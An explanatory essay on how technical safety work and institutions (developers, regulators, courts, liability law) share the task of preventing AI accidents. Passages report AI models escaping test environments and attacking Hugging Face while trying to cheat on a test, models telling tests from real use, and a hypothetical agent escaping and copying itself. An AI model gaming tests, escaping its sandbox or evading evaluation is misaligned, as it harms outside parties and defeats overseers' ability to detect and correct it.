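# How technical safety work and institutions share the task of preventing AI accidents

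## What an AI accident is and who can prevent one

An AI accident is harm from an AI system that nobody involved intended, whether or not someone was negligent. Examples include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian it failed to recognise and a hospital program giving some very sick patients too low a priority for care. Two kinds of activity reduce the number of such accidents. Technical safety work is research and engineering that makes AI systems, or the systems around them, less likely to cause harm. Institutional governance is the set of rules, incentives, checks and decision rights by which companies, regulators, courts and other bodies control what people do with AI, and it largely determines whether anyone takes the precautions that technical work makes available.

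### Accidents and misuse

Most modern AI systems learn their behaviour from large collections of examples rather than from rules written by engineers, so they can fail in ways their makers never foresaw. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts these failures into three types and illustrates each with invented but plausible scenarios.

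In a failure of robustness, unfamiliar input makes the system malfunction. The brief's example is a phone app that checks for early skin cancer but misses many cancers on dark skin, because its developer trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe. In a failure of specification, the system pursues a goal slightly different from the one its designer intended. During a wildfire, for example, navigation apps send drivers down streets that are empty because the residents have fled. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. In the brief's hypothetical example, dispatchers watch a program send ambulances to the wrong hospitals and don't intervene, because its odd decisions had always turned out well before.

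In an AI accident, nobody involved intends harm, unlike in misuse, such as an attack with a swarm of drones. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, draw the line slightly differently. They define misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and accidents as harms from systems that behave in unintended ways. The two definitions disagree when a system does exactly what its designers built it to do but injures someone nobody meant to injure. This is an accident under the first definition but not under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's.

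Some cases are hard to classify as accidents or misuse. In another of the CSET scenarios, insurgents paint patterns on school buses so that an air force's targeting software marks the buses as enemy vehicles. The air force did not mean to strike a school bus, but the insurgents intended the strike, so this is misuse. Still, they exploited a failure of robustness, and the engineering that prevents accidents of that type would have helped here too.

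*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes a common scheme that uses "misalignment" for cases where an AI system itself works towards a harmful result, and "accident" for outcomes that follow from error. Grace doubts that these categories help much when applied to specific scenarios. A definition based on human intention makes misalignment one possible cause of an accident, so it includes the 2026 cases of AI agents leaving their test environments.

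Official documents and databases often use a wider term, "AI incident". *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), proposes defining this as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly injures people, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or damages property, communities or the environment. An event that could lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". Neither definition depends on intent. Fraud that relies on a cloned voice is an AI incident but not an accident, because it is deliberate, so a count of incidents will overstate the number of accidents.

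### The dispute over the word

The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objects to the word "accident" in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a short post about existential risk from AI (in his use, the risk of human extinction). He argues that the word absolves the people who research, build and deploy the technology. He expects any technology whose harms fall largely on outsiders to normally be deployed recklessly unless it is regulated. He writes that the people responsible should have known better, and that some of them almost certainly did. He thinks "misuse" fits no better, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world and people are just willing to trade some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

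Several readers replied that people often get blamed for accidents. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed to President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. The commission had "accident" in its title, and its report assigned a good deal of blame. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought that when a commercial product is involved, the word "accident" makes people ask who failed to deal with the problem, as they did with Boeing after the crashes of its 737 MAX airliner.

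Technical usage mostly supports their view. The OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* collects definitions from many industries. Among them, the American and European aviation rules define an accident by its result, such as a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and do not mention fault. But as one of Krueger's readers noted, road-safety specialists have been moving away from the word because it suggests that no one is to blame. Since usage is divided, this section defines an accident as unintended harm, whether or not anyone was negligent. An investigation has to determine negligence in each case. Under this definition, if a company foresees that its product will injure some people, does not want those injuries and sells it anyway, the injuries are accidents, and the company may be badly at fault for them. Krueger would not call them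 accidents, because he holds that a known side effect is not one.

His main complaint is about pairing "accident" with "misuse", and the replies do less to rebut it. (Byrnes came to agree that the two make a poor dichotomy for existential risk.) If every unintended harm is an accident, and accidents come from carelessness, the remedy seems to be more careful developers, and the incentives that reward carelessness get overlooked. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had made much the same argument four years earlier. They wrote that talk of accidents and misuse focuses attention on the last step in a chain of causes, when in many situations changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Anyone who wants to prevent accidents therefore has to look at earlier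 causes and at everyone who could have changed the outcome.

### The actors

Seven kinds of actor matter, roughly in the order in which an AI system meets them.

| Actor | What this actor can prevent that the others cannot |
|---|---|
| Researcher, who studies how AI systems fail | A researcher can prevent accidents for which no remedy yet exists, by finding one. |
| Developer, which designs and trains the system | A developer can remove a flaw from the system itself before anyone else receives it. |
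| Outside evaluator, which tests the system independently | An outside evaluator can catch faults that the developer overlooked or had reason to play down. |
| Deployer, which puts the system to work | A deployer can stop a sound system from going into the wrong setting or into untrained hands. |
| Standards body, which writes shared specifications and tests | A standards body can prevent failures that arise because each company means something different by "safe". |
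| Regulator, a public authority with legal powers | A regulator can stop companies from skipping a precaution to get ahead of rivals, by requiring it of all of them. |
| Court, which decides disputes after harm | A court can deter a repeat of harm that no specific rule foresaw, by making those responsible pay for it. |

One organisation may hold several of these positions. A social media platform whose own chatbot answers the public is both developer and deployer. The positions may also be spread across several organisations. One company might supply a general image-recognition model, a second might build the skin-cancer app on top of it, and a clinic might offer the app to patients. The European Union's AI Act therefore splits its duties among providers of general-purpose models, providers of finished systems, and deployers, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. As quoted in *Whose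 Risks Count?* (2026), the Act calls whoever "develops an AI system and places it on the market" a "provider", and whoever uses the system "under its authority" a "deployer". The Act does not count a person who uses a system in private life as a deployer.

The work is shared because developers and deployers know different things. Developers know the limits and usual failures of their models but do not know how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the settings where harm happens, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single party sees the whole system, and that a law that put the entire burden on one party would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. The burden can also shift to those least able to carry it. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that software providers in some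 settings have pushed risk management onto end users.

Experts also tend to see responsibility as shared. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists rated how responsible each kind of actor is for dealing with 24 risks. Developers of general-purpose models were rated highest, with a median of "highly" to "primarily" responsible for nearly all of the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies were rated in the same range for most. These ratings show who the specialists think should act, not who could prevent the most harm, and a high rating is no evidence that a developer will do its part.

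Each outside check has a weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes pressures on developers to withhold information and put speed first, which are part of the reason evaluators exist. But the same experts warn that pre-release test results do not reliably predict risk in real use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Standards bodies started from very little. In 2021, Arnold and Toner found no commonly accepted definition of safe AI and no standard way to test a system for accident risk. Regulators often lack staff and expertise, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered the biggest practical obstacle to this kind of domestic intervention. On the evidence available up to December 2025, most AI risk management was still voluntary.

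Courts act last, after the harm has occurred, and they apply laws that legislators wrote for human conduct. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of how far such laws can deal with breaches by AI models and agents that a company operates. Legislators can make the courts' task easier. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, for example, extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software, who can therefore be held liable for accidents without proof of negligence.

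### Engineering controls and administrative controls

To prevent injuries from a power saw, a workshop owner can fit a guard over the blade or put up a sign telling workers to keep their hands clear. The guard is an engineering control, a precaution that is built into equipment or software and works without anyone having to remember it. The sign is an administrative control, a precaution that depends on people following a rule, procedure or warning. The sign works only if each worker notices, understands, remembers and obeys it on every cut, while the guard also protects workers who are tired or rushed.

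The same choice exists in software. The developer of the skin-cancer app could print a notice advising users with dark skin to see a doctor whatever the result, or program the app to give no verdict on any image unlike those in its tests. Arnold and Toner imagine an administrative control weakening on a tanker with a new computer vision system. A crew member is still supposed to keep watch in fog, but the system spots obstacles so well that captains begin to skip the watch occasionally.

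Engineering controls are not always the better choice, though. Every piece of protective equipment depends on administrative decisions, because somebody has to decide to buy the guard, fit it and keep it in repair, and a worker in a hurry may take it off. A control can also do harm when its designer has misjudged the situation. In another CSET scenario, an autopilot softens sudden movements of the control wheel to keep the aircraft stable, which prevents the pilots from correcting a fault. A safe default, a setting under which the precaution applies unless someone removes it, shares the guard's main advantage, since people don't have to do anything to keep it in effect.

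### Unknown, unused and insufficient precautions

Best practice means the precautions that competent people in a field accept as right at a given time. It changes as they learn, and it can be wrong. An accident can therefore relate to best practice in three ways, all of which the skin-cancer app can illustrate.

If nobody in the field had realised that accuracy could vary with skin colour, the precaution was **unknown**, and only research could have supplied it. If specialists routinely tested such apps on every skin tone but this developer did not, the precaution was **known but unused**. This is noncompliance, whether the cause was choice, pressure, ignorance or error, and the developer lacked a reason or a requirement to run the test. If the developer ran the test and the app passed but still missed cancers because cheap phone cameras blur dark tones in poor light, the precaution was **used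 and insufficient**. Stricter enforcement of the same test would not have helped, because the developer needed a better test, a second safeguard behind it, or a decision to keep the app off those phones.

All three occur. Arnold and Toner observe that history is full of accidents that "no one could have seen coming" at the time, and of others in which people dismissed known risks or failed to make obvious fixes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current techniques lower the failure rate of AI systems, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. Normal accident theory is more pessimistic, holding that severe failures are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) applies this theory to general-purpose AI and adds that audits before release may miss abilities that appear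 only afterwards. Even if the theory is right, it applies to a whole class of systems over a long period, so it gives a developer no reason to skip a test that catches some failures, though it is a good reason to keep monitoring a system that has passed.

Real accidents are harder to sort into the three groups than imaginary ones. As Arnold and Toner remark, disasters tend to look predictable and preventable in retrospect. An investigator can therefore easily mistake a precaution that was unknown at the time for one that was neglected. The fair test is what competent people accepted before the accident. Knowledge also varies along the supply chain, so a developer may be well aware of a weakness that the clinic using its product has never heard of. The precaution still counts as known but unused because the field knew about it. The clinic's ignorance affects how much blame it deserves and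 what the remedy should be, which may be as simple as making the developer tell its customers.

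## Whether better methods or better compliance matters more

A precaution prevents an accident only if it works and somebody takes it. Steven Byrnes applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can figure things out and get things done much as most human adults can. He argues that avoiding a catastrophic AGI accident requires a procedure that reliably produces a safe system, and that everyone who builds AGI has to follow it. He thinks no such procedure exists yet, and he is trying to supply part of one through his research.

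Byrnes often compares the problem to nuclear power. Enrico Fermi worked out how to control a chain reaction with control rods before he began building the first reactor, and Byrnes thinks AI researchers should likewise have a solution ready years before anyone needs it. He doesn't expect the first solution to be complete. Control rods made reactors much safer, and later designs that stay safe without an operator's help made them safer still. But Chernobyl had control rods too, and Byrnes blames that accident on people not following best practice.

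He says technical researchers can't eliminate noncompliance by themselves, but they can make it less common by developing practices that are hard to get wrong and easy to adopt. One such practice would be a check that starts automatically with every training run.

### A worked example

Suppose a method prevents a certain accident with probability 0.9 when a developer follows it. Suppose also that a developer follows it with probability 0.6, and that any developer who doesn't has the accident. The chance of avoiding the accident is then 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54.

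| Case | Chance that the method works | Chance that the developer follows it | Chance of no accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Perfect method, same compliance | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Same method, better compliance | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Slightly weaker but cheaper method | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Perfecting the method gains little here because four in ten developers would still ignore it. Compliance has more room to improve, and a one-point rise in it adds 0.9 of a point to the overall chance, compared with 0.6 for a one-point rise in the method's reliability. If instead nine in ten developers followed a method that worked 60% of the time, perfecting the method would raise the overall chance from 0.54 to 0.90. If the method never worked, even full compliance would prevent no accidents.

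The cheaper method in the last row is the kind of contribution Byrnes has in mind. It fails a little more often, but enough extra developers adopt it that it does better than even a perfect method would at the old price.

The assumption that careless developers always have an accident is harsh. If half of them avoid one by luck, the starting chance of avoiding an accident is 0.74. A perfect method raises it to 0.80, and compliance of 0.9 raises it to 0.86. If 70% of them avoid one by luck, both improvements raise the chance by the same amount. Compliance therefore matters most for precautions that are very dangerous to skip.

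The chance that every developer complies falls as the number of developers grows. If twenty developers each have a 98% chance of complying and decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. That leaves about a one in three chance that at least one lapses. With five developers the chance that all comply is about 0.90, and with a hundred it is about 0.13. For a 95% chance that all twenty comply, each would need about a 99.7% chance of complying.

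Real developers don't decide independently, since they watch the same competitors and read the same research. These shared pressures raise the probability that all twenty comply above 0.67, though never above 0.98. They also make it more likely that when one developer lapses, several others lapse at the same time.

One developer's lapse determines the overall outcome only if it can harm everyone. If one skin-cancer app is badly tested and its nineteen rivals are well tested, the badly tested one harms only its own users. For accidents like that, the average level of compliance matters more than the behaviour of the worst developer.

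### Casper's case for institutions

In 2025 Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, argued that the field had its priorities wrong. Much of it works on alignment, which for him means getting AI systems to serve the goals and intentions of the people who operate them. He argued that success at this would be enough for safety only if no catastrophe could arise from complex effects across society, and if the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. He thought both conditions highly uncertain. Powerful technologies have usually spread after being invented, and he wrote that when AI spreads, some leading developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

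He then asked whether, if AI causes a catastrophe, the people who trigger it are likely to have been following what their field regarded as the best safety practice. He concluded from the history of wars and engineering disasters that this is very unlikely. His main example was nuclear technology. Engineers have all but solved what he called its alignment problem, because reactors reliably produce energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to. People are still in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons.

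Casper therefore wants the field to focus on building governments' capacity, making AI companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters. He suspects the emphasis on alignment persists partly because it suits the companies. If the danger comes from the AI rather than its makers, the solution is to let the makers build it properly, which could also bring them enormous wealth and power.

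Casper's nuclear weapons example is weaker for accidents than for AI risk in general, because a government that launches a missile intends the damage, which makes it misuse. Nuclear power is a closer comparison. Casper himself is glad that catastrophic failures there are so rare, and good engineering deserves some of the credit.

His question about best practice also doesn't settle where the effort should go. Suppose a method works only 10% of the time and only 10% of developers follow it. Out of a hundred developers, the ninety who ignore the method have accidents, and so do nine of the ten who follow it. Full compliance would reduce the number of accidents only from 99 to 90, so the fact that 90 of the 99 involve noncompliance is not a strong case for focusing on institutions.

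### Byrnes's reply and Casper's answer

Byrnes gave much the same answer to Casper's question but still disagreed with him. He too thought that people following best practice were unlikely to trigger the catastrophe. But he also expects that AI far beyond human ability will probably cause human extinction. To avoid that, he replied, people must either never build such AI, or both devise adequate practices and make sure the relevant parties follow them. He considered all of these very hard. He thought good practices were still worth developing even though people might ignore them.

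Byrnes illustrated this with laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which work at one of four biosafety levels. He complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology was studying potential pandemic viruses at level 2, which he considers inadequate for the purpose, but he said this didn't make it a waste of time to invent the equipment and methods of level 4, the strictest. He wants people to do four jobs, which can all be done at the same time. Some would invent high-containment technology and make it as cheap and easy to use as possible, and others would press laboratories to use it. A third group would argue that research on these viruses shouldn't happen at all while its risks outweigh its benefits, and a fourth would work to stop bioterrorists.

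After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models being tested had broken into other organisations' systems, the software engineer Martin Fowler (2026) also drew a comparison with laboratories. In *Fragments*, he likened the episodes to a virus escaping from one.

Casper answered that he had never said alignment solutions shouldn't exist. He wrote that it is good that high-containment methods exist and that nuclear weapons don't explode by accident. He was addressing the leading AI companies and their allies, who he thought focused on alignment more than its usefulness justified. He went further, claiming that alignment methods are more likely than not good enough already, and that improving them hastens the arrival of powerful AI and makes misuse more dangerous.

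Byrnes called the first of these claims coherent but strongly disagreed with it, because he expects future AI to differ from today's in ways that make alignment much harder. He wished Casper had written two essays, one arguing that institutions need more attention and the other that alignment needs less, and he would have agreed with one of them.

They also disagreed about whether the field treats safety as only a technical problem. Byrnes said that practically every alignment researcher he could think of talks about governance and about competition driving safety standards down, and that several organisations had moved people or money in that direction. Casper replied that he was judging what people do, and that most of those in certain technical specialties act as if the technical problem were the whole problem. Byrnes objected that this was circular, because anyone who defines the field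 as its technical specialists will find it doing technical work.

A 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, one of the companies Casper criticises, offers some support to both him and Byrnes. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out the company's approach to harms large enough to damage humanity significantly. They call technical work "only half of the picture" and say the industry needs agreed standards and best practices, so that competition doesn't lead companies to cut corners on safety. That fits Byrnes's account of what researchers believe. But they leave out what they call structural risks, meaning harms that come from incentives, culture and the interaction of many parties, because addressing these often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily provide. Casper could fairly reply that he is worried about the risks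 they leave out.

Shah and colleagues also set aside "mistakes", in which an AI system causes harm without knowing it will. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to make severe harm from mistakes unlikely. By "severe" they mean damage on the scale of humanity, so this expectation doesn't cover a misdiagnosed patient or a local blackout.

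A year earlier, other experts had rated political, legal and social measures as equal in importance to technical ones, partly because people always apply technical solutions within a wider social context. Their *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reviews technical measures and finds none that can prove a system safe.

### Reducing the alignment tax and paying it

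Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, divides the work by how it affects the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an AI system that does what its developers intend. Markovial and Dakara describe two extremes and expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between them. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as any other, so nobody has a reason to release an unaligned one. At the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless, and a developer must choose between an unaligned system and none.

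In a 2020 talk, Christiano distinguished reducing the alignment tax from paying it. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*, researchers can reduce it by making existing algorithms easier to align, or by speeding up work on algorithms that are already easier to align. Paying it means persuading individual developers to accept the cost, or helping groups of them coordinate to accept it together. For example, if the safe version of a coding assistant costs 10% more to run, researchers might cut the extra cost to 2%. Alternatively, a company might accept the 10% out of conviction, or because a regulator has imposed the same cost on all its rivals.

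A technical advance can improve compliance without changing anyone's attitude, because a developer that would never accept a 10% tax may accept 2% without much thought. Willingness alone isn't always enough, however. Near the maximum tax, even the most conscientious company can't build a useful aligned system, and only research or a decision not to build will help.

The tax doesn't account for all noncompliance, though. Even when a precaution carries no tax, an engineer may not know about it or may set it up wrongly. That engineer needs training, a warning or a safe default.

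Some technical work serves institutions directly. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) covers research that makes governance more workable, rather than research that makes AI systems themselves safer. One example would be a tool that lets an inspector confirm that a developer ran a required test. The paper acknowledges that solving every problem it lists would not solve AI governance. Shah and colleagues mention another connection. If researchers learn to train models towards any target they choose, regulators can require behaviour that nobody knows how to define precisely.

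### Whether safety research can make accidents more likely

Byrnes's argument assumes that a better method does no harm. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, doubts this. In 2024 he argued that the safety of any technical advance in AI depends on who has it and what they do with it. His examples are standard goals of safety research. An AI system that obeys its users will also help a user write code for a dangerous system. Tools that reveal how a model works inside let developers build the next one faster. A truthful system will give truthful answers to someone building something unsafe.

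Critch also claimed that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring more powerful AI sooner. Companies want products that do what customers ask, so when researchers find a way to make a model do what people want, companies use it almost at once to release products sooner and to build better programming tools for their own staff. This could increase the number of accidents. Suppose a company halves its failure rate, from ten failures per hundred installations to five. If the better product sells so well that installations rise from one hundred to three hundred, the number of failures rises from ten to fifteen.

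Critch asks researchers to think through how companies and governments will use their results. He wasn't arguing against safety research, and he doesn't think moving faster is always worse. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public understand what was happening. He also allows that a long delay could be dangerous if unused computing power accumulated, since a later system might suddenly use it.

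Few of the readers who replied disputed that safety work can be misused, but they mostly disagreed about what to conclude from that. One argued that the answer depends on which danger is larger. If the main risk is that nobody can get AI to do what they want, and the risk of AI obeying the wrong people is much smaller, then research on obedience is likely to help overall, even if it speeds up AI development. Another thought that researchers who avoided alignment so as not to contribute to harm would take little comfort in that choice if AGI arrived and nobody had a good plan for aligning it. This reader wanted work that advances alignment more than it advances AI's abilities, but admitted that it is very hard to tell in advance which work will do so.

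A third reader proposed an exception for technical work that strengthens safety culture, such as public demonstrations of how easily people can strip the safeguards from a released model. But someone else pointed out that such work helps because its results are public, and that a company could use the same technique privately to get round those safeguards. That comes close to conceding Critch's point, since the two cases differ only in who has the technique. Another reader suggested aligning AI with human flourishing instead of with its users' wishes. Critch liked the aim but said that without some idea of how people will use such work, nobody can check whether it will serve human flourishing.

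Critch is surely right that people can misuse any of these advances. His claim about speed is harder to assess, because he bases "almost always" on fifteen years of observing the debate and gives no measurements. It is most convincing for techniques that customers will pay for, like those that make a chatbot follow instructions. Better isolation for a test environment does little to speed up a product's release, because it doesn't make the product more attractive. For the same reason, a company has little commercial motive to adopt it. Regulators or customers may therefore need to insist most on the safety work that is least likely to speed up deployment.

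### Narayanan and Kapoor on ordinary accidents

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that developers and deployers should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They wrote that how well these companies do this depends on their incentives and on progress in methods. These two factors are close to Byrnes's two conditions, but Narayanan and Kapoor are far more optimistic about both.

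Narayanan and Kapoor think that poorly controlled AI will often make too many errors to be worth selling, so in many cases companies will have enough commercial reason to prevent accidents. They think safety regulation should cover the remaining cases. They also think AI can borrow many safety methods from other fields. Engineers already build machines that return to a safe state when they malfunction, and computer security specialists already limit each program to the access it needs for its task. AI researchers have added other methods, such as systems that learn when to refer a decision to a human. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that technical safety research looks unsuccessful only when people expect it to guarantee that a superintelligent AI will share human values. They think it has produced a great many ideas for helping companies have fewer accidents.

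Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on incentives comes partly from self-driving cars, where they believe safety helped determine which companies succeeded. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax. Safety may have contributed to these results, but a few companies are a small sample, and Waymo could also have pulled ahead for other reasons.

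They also offer the counterexample of social media companies, which have arguably neglected the harms of their recommendation algorithms. Market forces did little to correct them, because the harms of a social media feed are much harder to trace than those of a faulty car. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once.

In the older history that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, competition made steamboats, mining, meatpacking and several other American industries less safe, and this stopped only when regulation forced companies to bear the costs of their own carelessness. So the market incentives they rely on often need institutional support. This history supports Casper's priorities more than the optimistic tone of their essay suggests.

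They name three situations in which their optimism might be misplaced. Competition could be so intense that the usual pressures towards safety break down. A company could be so large that its bankruptcy would be little consolation, for example if an AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device destroyed vast amounts of people's data. Or a small, obscure deployer could lose control of an agent that escapes and copies itself. They class this last case as misalignment rather than accident, and consider such a catastrophe speculative, partly because an AI system has to perform reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones.

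The events of July 2026 expose a gap in that reasoning. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Nobody had trusted OpenAI's models with anything important. The attack was not catastrophic, but it harmed an outside company during the testing that is supposed to reveal such behaviour in time.

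In May 2026, two months before the attack, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their general position in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after their essay. They urged governments to spread defences across society instead of resorting to extraordinary restrictions on AI companies. They admitted that this approach requires governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, and they described the American federal government as sclerotic. They were writing about misuse, but the admission applies to accidents too.

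### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on how far the effects of one developer's lapse would spread. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an accident to harm mainly the country where it happens. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not, in the same way, nuclear power, because a country that neglected reactor safety would suffer the consequences itself. If AI accidents resemble reactor accidents, each country has a reason to regulate its own industry, and an occasional lapse is tolerable. Byrnes considers a system that copies itself across the internet and threatens everyone. In that case the calculation with twenty developers applies, and even 98% compliance is too low.

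They also disagree about whether adequate methods already exist, partly because they have different systems in mind. Casper thinks current alignment methods are probably sufficient. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident in the tools for preventing ordinary accidents. Neither claim would satisfy Byrnes, who worries about systems nobody has built yet. Even for present systems the evidence is mixed, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found current techniques too unreliable for many high-stakes uses.

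The attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle the question either, because people disagree about what kind of failure it was. As Lawfare points out, OpenAI's disclosure describes neither negligence nor a misconfigured test environment. If that account is accurate, the company took the accepted precautions and they were insufficient, which is an argument for more research. But OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing the event that way. Fowler blamed AI companies for not putting sufficient controls in place. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, made a similar argument when William Brangham (2026) interviewed him for the PBS NewsHour segment *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*. Marcus wanted the law to require companies to monitor their agents and check that their test environments work, with criminal liability for those that cause harm by failing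 to do so. He added that the required practices must change over time, so even his proposal depends on developing better methods.

Critch's claim about speed is also one that researchers could in principle test. They would need to know how much sooner companies released their systems because of a particular safety technique, how many accidents the extra use caused, and how many the technique prevented. None of these authors offers such figures.

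The remaining dispute is about how long institutions will face their present difficulties. One reader of Casper's essay argued that people will build AI much more capable than themselves, probably within a few decades, and that if they can control or align it, it will help them solve most of the coordination problems that now look stubborn. On that view, a few decades of technical work matter more than anything else. Casper thinks ordinary institutions are unlikely to lose control in this way, and he warned that people can use the belief that they will to justify harmful actions. The reader replied that the argument was about greater intelligence making cooperation easier, not about a small group seizing power. Casper expects the work of checking those who build and use AI to continue for as long as the technology exists, however good the methods become.

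## How the cost of a precaution decides who adopts it

A company deciding whether to take a precaution compares the cost with the losses it expects to avoid, which may be much smaller than the losses the precaution would prevent for everyone else. Economists who study accident law have explained what creates this gap, what closes it, and why a cheaper method of prevention can sometimes achieve the same result as a stricter law.

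### The adoption rule

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was negligent for leaving nobody on board a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. He reasoned that an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm the accident would do. Lawyers call this test the Hand formula.

In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the economist Steven Shavell models the best level of care as the one that minimizes the sum of the cost of care and the expected harm. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes bears this whole sum, so it chooses the best level of care out of self-interest. If it pays for only part of the harm, it takes too little care.

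The same reasoning gives a rule for a single precaution that a company either takes or skips. Suppose the precaution costs c and lowers the probability of an accident by q. An accident would do total harm H, and the company would bear a share s of it through compensation, lost customers and damage to its own property. On average the precaution saves the company s × q × H, so a company that considers only its own costs adopts it when

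s × q × H > c

Harm to strangers counts for society as much as harm to the company, so society gains when

q × H > c

The two conditions are the same only if s is 1, meaning that the company bears all the harm.

Suppose a company is about to deploy an AI agent that could cause an accident with $1 billion in harm. A better monitoring system would cost $2 million and lower the probability of that accident by half a percentage point. The system is worth $5 million to society but only $0.5 million to the company, which would bear a tenth of the harm, so the company skips it. The table shows what would change its decision.

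| Change | Value to the company | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 million | $2 million | Skips |
| Cost falls to $0.4 million | $0.5 million | $0.4 million | Adopts |
| Company's share rises to 0.5 | $2.5 million | $2 million | Adopts |
| Cost falls to $1 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | Skips |
| Company's share rises to 0.25 | $1.25 million | $2 million | Skips |
| Cost falls to $1 million and share rises to 0.25 | $1.25 million | $1 million | Adopts |

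Engineers could solve this problem by making the system five times cheaper, or legislators could solve it by making the company pay for half the harm. If neither can go that far, a smaller change from each is enough, but both are needed.

Some precautions cost more than they are worth, even to society as a whole. If the monitoring system cost $8 million and prevented $5 million of harm on average, a law that forced the company to buy it would waste an average of $3 million. Researchers would first have to reduce the cost. At $3 million, the system would be worth having, and the company would buy it if it bore more than 60% of the harm.

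The decision also depends on how effective the company believes the system is. If it thinks the system lowers the probability by only 0.001, it will value the system at $0.1 million, whatever the true benefit. A trustworthy measurement of q can therefore change the decision even if the price and the law stay the same.

### Why a company bears only part of the harm

A company's share of the harm depends first on who gets hurt. If a coding assistant deletes its customers' files, they stop paying for it, so the company bears much of the harm as lost sales. If an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers, the stranger isn't a customer who can cancel, so the company suffers only through damage to its reputation and whatever a court makes it pay.

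A court can't make a company pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of $30,000. He also imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses because the company stands to lose only its $100 million.

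For an uninsured company, then, liability can't raise s above the company's assets divided by H. If the company in the worked example bears only a tenth of the harm because it owns only $100 million, no court can raise its share to half. If the possible harm were $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the limit would fall from 0.1 to 0.001. The company could still lose at most $100 million, so it would have no more reason to prevent the larger accident than the smaller one.

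This limit matters less under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took too little care. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm, so a precaution only makes payment less likely, whereas under negligence the precaution removes the liability. Suppose the agent has a 3% chance of causing the accident without the monitoring system and a 2.5% chance with it, and the company owns $100 million. Under strict liability, the system saves the company $0.5 million on average, which is less than its $2 million cost. Under negligence, it saves the whole expected payment of $3 million, so the company adopts it.

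But a negligence rule works this way only if courts know which precautions are worth taking and can tell whether the company took them. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which a court can't readily observe. A court would have similar trouble telling how attentively a company's staff read the alerts from a monitoring system.

Insurance can make more money available to victims, but companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others. Governments can require companies to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets before they operate. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2004), Shavell finds that such requirements may improve companies' decisions but may also exclude some that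 ought to be allowed to operate.

Compulsory insurance tends to strengthen the incentive to take care if insurers can see how careful a company is, and to weaken it if they can't. Shavell expects that insurers can verify that a company has installed a safety device more easily than they can judge how well it trains its operators. An insurer could therefore reward an engineering control more easily than an administrative one, which gives researchers another reason to build good habits into equipment or software.

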